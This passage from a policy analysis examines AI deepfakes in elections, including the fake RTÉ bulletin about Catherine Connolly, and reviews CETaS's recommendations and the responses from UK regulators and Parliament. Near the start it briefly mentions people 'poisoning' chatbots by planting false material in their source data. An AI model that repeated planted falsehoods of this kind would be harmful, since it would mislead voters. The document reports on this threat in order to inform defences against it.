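Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warned against mistaking the relative calm of 2024 for stability. CETaS took a similar view in November 2025 in Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, which covers financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that is harder to debunk. Stockwell thought some political parties were making matters worse, as were people who "poisoned" chatbots by planting false material in the data the chatbots draw on.

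Two of these threats appeared in Ireland's presidential election that autumn. In September, deepfake videos on Meta's platforms showed one of the candidates, Heather Humphreys, endorsing fraudulent investments, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Scam Uses Irish Presidential Candidate's Likeness to Promote Fraudulent Investments* (2025). The scammers presumably wanted money rather than votes, but they still attributed invented statements to a candidate during an election.

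The other example was a fake video reporting that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from the presidential election, which appeared late on a Tuesday night, three days before the vote. It imitated the main evening news on RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, including the presenter Sharon Ní Bheoláin and the political correspondent. The fake correspondent said that Humphreys would become president by default, according to EDMO Ireland, which studies disinformation. The video came from a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI", so attentive viewers might have realised it was fake.

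RTÉ reported that Ireland's Electoral Commission learned of the video that evening and alerted the platforms through channels they had agreed on beforehand. People had watched it more than 30,000 times before it was removed, according to Pinsent Masons' *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights*.

It is hard to see how the video could have changed the result. Ireland has more than five million people, so even if every view came from a different voter, the video reached only a small part of the electorate. Some of those viewers would have known it was fake, and the rest had until Friday to find out. Connolly's victory doesn't show that the video was harmless, though, because she was already the leading candidate and could have won with fewer votes.

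The video is a better test of Simon and Altay's argument that AI can make a fake look more realistic but can hardly make its source seem more trustworthy. Whoever made the video tried to get round that problem by copying a broadcaster that people already trusted, including its presenter and correspondent.

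## What CETaS recommended and how press, Parliament and regulators responded

CETaS wanted action against AI fakes even though its researchers had no proof that the fakes had changed an election result. Most journalists covering its reports led with the danger in May 2024 and with the lack of an effect in September.

### The press coverage

LBC's *Action needed to protect election from AI disinformation, study says* (2024) reprints a PA news agency story that The Independent also ran. It opens with the possibility of deepfakes creating false political endorsements, and mentions the limited evidence of any effect on election results in the third paragraph.

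PA also altered that finding slightly. Horton (2024), in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election*, reported limited evidence that AI had stopped an expected winner from winning. PA wrote of limited evidence that AI "will directly impact election results", which turns a finding about past elections into a forecast. PA also reported that the researchers had warned that AI was eroding trust in elections, when they had described only early signs of damage. But CETaS had encouraged the emphasis on danger, with Stockwell telling reporters that regulators needed to act "before it's too late".

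In September, the IET opened its article by stating that AI fakes "did not meaningfully impact election results". The Turing had made the weaker claim, quoted by BCS, that there was "no evidence" of a meaningful impact. Carter kept "no evidence" in the headline but dropped "meaningfully". In its own article in The Strategist, CETaS presented the reassurance alongside its worries about harassment and lost trust.

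Both reports found no clear evidence of a changed result but early signs of other harm, though anyone who read only the headlines might have thought that CETaS had changed its mind over the summer. The coverage probably changed because the election had passed. In November, UKTN again led on harm, with a headline about AI content amplifying "harmful narratives".

### The proposals before the UK vote

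The May proposals had to work within five weeks, so most relied on cooperation rather than new law. CETaS asked the Electoral Commission and Ofcom, the communications regulator, to write guidelines on political parties' use of AI in campaigning and to seek voluntary agreements with the parties, according to Horton. Parties would have to label AI-generated election material clearly. The two regulators would also work with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which regulates many British newspapers, on guidance for reporting content that was, or was alleged to be, AI-generated. Official voter information would warn people about fakes that gave the wrong time or place for voting.

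CETaS also proposed that the Defending Democracy Taskforce and the Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit run exercises with local election officials, news outlets and social media companies. These would simulate deepfakes of candidates and attempts to keep voters at home. Such practice would teach officials whom to call if a deepfake appeared on polling day. Under the other proposal, the taskforce would keep a live store of AI-generated material from recent and upcoming elections. Such a store, with clear rules for what to include, would have given CETaS a firmer basis for its own counts.

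A voluntary agreement is quick, but it binds only the parties that sign it, and members of the public made most of the fakes that went viral in Britain. Others besides CETaS wanted one. The Electoral Reform Society's *Four steps to protect our elections from AI interference* describes a joint letter urging the parties to reach an agreement. The letter's signatories included the consumer champion Martin Lewis and the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales.

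Some later government work covers similar ground. *Online disinformation and AI threat guidance for electoral candidates and officials* advises returning officers, who run elections locally, to contact the Electoral Commission and a named police officer if they learn of a deepfake of a candidate. In March 2026 the government also promised to agree a campaign code of conduct with the parties and the Commission before that May's elections, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary publications. That promise was part of a response to the abuse of candidates rather than to AI.

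### The November framework

By November CETaS had more time to work with, and it organised its proposals around the life of a fake, from its creation to its effect on the public. Stockwell lists four aims:

- **Curtail generation:** discourage people from making disinformation, by reviewing defamation, privacy and electoral law, and attach provenance records to genuine content from government and other sectors.
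- **Constrain dissemination:** limit how far fakes spread, with a new Ofcom code, common tests for deepfake detectors and fuller Electoral Commission guidance for parties.
- **Counteract engagement:** change how people encounter fakes, chiefly through better IPSO guidance for journalists.
- **Empower society:** help the public and researchers to expose fakes, through media literacy, access to platform data and a review of regulators' powers.

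Provenance records don't fit the first aim well. A record showing that a video came from a government department doesn't stop anyone from making a fake, though it may help viewers tell the two apart.

CETaS recommended guidance for journalists because it found that news coverage may have helped the Secret Service fake spread. The guidance would cover when to report on a fake and how to do so without promoting it, for instance by leaving out the link. However, people who have already seen a fake need to hear that it is false, and a news report may be the best way to reach them. CETaS also favoured tools that let ordinary users check facts together. Gilbert + Tobin reports that the researchers cited a study in which this reduced false information by 62 per cent.

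### Electoral law and edited adverts

Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 bans false statements of fact about a candidate's "personal character or conduct". Publishing a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe could break that law, but publishing a fake document about a party's pension plans probably would not. According to Gilbert + Tobin, CETaS wanted the ban to cover disinformation more broadly, including false claims about policies. Stockwell also called for the Ministry of Justice to review whether electoral law, much of which predates AI, was adequate.

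The objection is that policy claims are often hard to call true or false. If a candidate says that a rival's plans will cost every family £1,000 a year, the answer may depend on assumptions about growth and spending that economists dispute, and judges could end up ruling on ordinary campaign arguments. Beyond the Vote reports that in March 2026 the government declined to extend section 106 to political statements, citing the need to protect robust debate. It was replying to the Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs examining the security of candidates and elections, and not to CETaS. The need to protect debate is a good reason to exclude policy claims but a weaker reason to exclude fabricated footage, because a court can decide whether a politician said certain words without deciding whether the policy would work.

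CETaS's proposal for campaign adverts was narrower. The Elections Act 2022 requires online campaign material to carry a digital imprint identifying who is responsible for it, but the imprint doesn't have to disclose any editing. Stockwell proposed amending the Act so that a digitally edited advert would also carry a provenance record, embedded in the file, showing who had edited it and how. A platform or journalist could then see, for example, that a campaign had replaced the background of a photograph.

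The proposal covers basic editing software as well as generative AI. Almost all professional adverts are edited, so most would need a record, and voters could easily start ignoring labels based on these records. Taking a screenshot can also remove the record. More seriously, someone who anonymously smears a candidate has no reason to attach one. The rule would do more to keep parties honest about their editing than to stop fakes like those of Wes Streeting and Luke Akehurst.

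The Representation of the People Bill, which the House of Lords was still examining in late November 2026, gave Parliament a chance to update election law. Full Fact told MPs that the Bill did not address misinformation and disinformation, and that amendments on online safety and media literacy had been rejected because the Bill's scope was narrow.

### What regulators can do

A basic problem for an Ofcom code on disinformation is that Ofcom has few powers over false content that is legal. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which the Online Safety Act required Ofcom to set up, explains how this happened. A 2021 draft of the law would have let Ofcom regulate some legal content that risked significant harm to adults, which people expected to include various types of disinformation. Those powers were dropped from the Bill in late 2022, but the plan for an advisory committee stayed.

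The committee doesn't want Ofcom to have a broad role. In its October 2026 report, it argues that overreacting to disinformation may be a greater threat than disinformation itself, because the measures needed to eliminate it would end an open society. It compares asking what Ofcom is doing about online misinformation to asking what it is doing about people making mistakes on the internet. The comparison is fair for honest errors, but not for someone who fakes a news bulletin to keep voters at home. The committee supports work on particular harms, including fraud and foreign interference, so a code on covert foreign operations would be easier to defend than one on disinformation in general.

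CETaS has since made at least one request that fits Ofcom's role better. In February 2026 it recommended that Ofcom examine the financial incentives behind AI-enabled disinformation in a planned consultation on fraudulent advertising, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026).

Stockwell also told MPs that it was unclear whether Ofcom and the Electoral Commission had the powers, resources and plans to deal with a serious AI threat. He wanted the AI Central Risk Function, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to work with both regulators to find the gaps. This would be inexpensive and useful, but it wouldn't close the gaps by itself, and Parliament deliberately left Ofcom without powers over most legal falsehoods.

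Ball reports that in October 2026 the Electoral Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, complained of having to apply laws from 1983 and 2000 to online campaigns. He also said the Commission thought it had detected "algorithmic bias", meaning that a platform had changed which political views it recommended during an election. He did not name the platform and said UK law offered no remedy.

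The Commission has nevertheless started looking for deepfakes. In a pilot during the May 2026 local elections, an AI system analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff reviewed those and referred ten that were "really quite misleading" to social media companies or the police. In future the Commission aims to tell candidates and parties about a significant deepfake within three hours of its appearance, without waiting to find out who made it, because Rangarajan thinks a deepfake takes roughly that long to go viral.

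About one flagged post in 15 was seriously misleading, which is manageable when staff have only 147 posts to read. But these figures don't show how many misleading posts the system missed. Checking a random sample of the other posts would hardly help, because misleading posts are so rare. Even if the system had missed 90, a sample of 10,000 posts would most likely contain none. The Commission could learn more by adding its own fakes to the test data and counting how many the system caught.

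Rangarajan said the misleading posts had no great effect in May. He also doubted that the Commission was the best body to monitor social media on a large scale, and wanted the UK to develop a national capability that the Commission could use.

### Data, public warnings and schools

CETaS wanted a law requiring platforms to give trusted researchers data on harmful disinformation campaigns. Researchers could then trace many more fakes than the three CETaS examined in the US, and test whether platforms' countermeasures worked. Someone would have to decide who counts as trusted, and the data could expose the private behaviour of ordinary users. Stockwell described the requirement as covering "identified" campaigns, which may be too narrow, since researchers also need data to discover unidentified ones. Parliament has moved some way towards the proposal with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025,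 which allows ministers to make regulations requiring platforms to provide information for independent research into online safety.

For the most serious cases, CETaS proposed a public warning system modelled on Canada's Critical Election Incident Public Protocol. Full Fact's *Crisis response protocols* explains that a panel of senior Canadian officials judges whether an incident could stop an election from being free and fair, and can tell the public if so. Full Fact calls the UK an outlier among its allies for having no published equivalent.

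A warning could affect the vote, particularly if the fake had damaged the governing party and the warning came from officials who work for that party's ministers. It could also draw attention to a fake that few people had seen. CETaS therefore wanted a high threshold for issuing one. The Electoral Commission's alerts avoid some of this risk because they go to candidates and parties, but the candidate must still convince the public that a video is fake.

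In July 2025 the DSIT minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that "no serious information incidents" had affected the integrity of the 2024 general election or the 2025 local elections, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025). This is consistent with CETaS's findings, but nobody outside government can check it without a published threshold for what counts as a serious incident.

The slowest of the main proposals was to make digital literacy and critical thinking compulsory in primary and secondary schools, as in Finland, with voluntary courses for adults. Pupils would learn about deepfakes, how to verify content and how algorithms work. Adults are harder to reach, and Stockwell acknowledged that very few people had used the resources already available. Full Fact's *Briefing on the Elections Bill* cites an Ofcom survey in which 46 per cent of people were unsure whether they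 had seen a deepfake about the election, so there is a clear need for this teaching. But lessons that only taught pupils to be suspicious could do harm, because people already tend to doubt true news too much. Pupils would also need practice in recognising reliable reports.

The UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) would lower the voting age to 16, which would make school lessons more important because many pupils would be about to vote. The government published a media literacy strategy in 2026, but this is not the compulsory teaching CETaS wanted.

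### The MPs' inquiry and CETaS's influence

In December 2024, the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into the general election. Stockwell submitted evidence for CETaS on 24 January 2025. He asked MPs for the changes to the law and for a balanced view of AI, saying it could help poorer parties produce adverts and could translate or summarise manifestos for voters.

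The committee published its report, *Review of the 2024 general election* (2025), on 22 July, and the replies from the government and the Electoral Commission on 16 October. Full Fact quotes the committee's view that electoral law and policy "has struggled to keep pace" with misinformation and disinformation. Stockwell had made a similar argument about AI, but this doesn't show that he persuaded the committee, because many others have made it too, including the head of the Electoral Commission.

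There is firmer evidence that other people used CETaS's work. In October 2024 a group met at St George's House, a centre for discussion at Windsor Castle, to consider AI's effect on elections. The May report was a key part of their preparatory reading, according to St George's House (2024). BCS also cited the September report in its evidence to the Speaker's Conference. These examples show that CETaS informed the debate, but not that it changed a policy.

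The Electoral Commission's alert system looks much like what CETaS would have recommended, but Rangarajan justified it by citing the fake video in Ireland that showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing. The official guidance for candidates also resembles the May proposals. Officials may have drawn on CETaS in both cases, but they could easily have reached the same ideas by watching the same elections.

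### The rejected ban on political deepfakes

On 30 November 2026, during the Lords debate on the Representation of the People Bill, several peers called for a ban on AI-generated fake videos and audio of politicians. The government refused, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell what was real online (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). CETaS had not asked for such a ban. In its November 2024 report, it was cautious about the broad prohibitions in Singapore, South Korea and Brazil because they might affect free speech, according to Gilbert + Tobin.

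The peers were addressing a real gap in the law. In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. He reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who told him it did not meet the legal test for a crime. Mortimer explains that the Online Safety Act would probably cover only sexual deepfakes of politicians. A politician could sue for defamation over other kinds, but suing is expensive and the person responsible is often anonymous. Extending section 106 might not have helped Freeman either, since it concerns candidates and he was not standing for election at the time.

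The government's objection is strong if a ban would require platforms to detect and remove deepfakes automatically, because their software would miss some fakes and remove some genuine footage. It is less convincing as a reason not to prosecute anyone, because police could use other evidence, such as the files on a suspect's computer or proof that the politician was somewhere else at the time. Canada banned "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures in June 2026, with exemptions for parody and satire (Nichols, 2026, *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures*). Those exemptions protect jokes, but they also give people who make smears a reason to claim they were joking, as many did in Britain in 2024.
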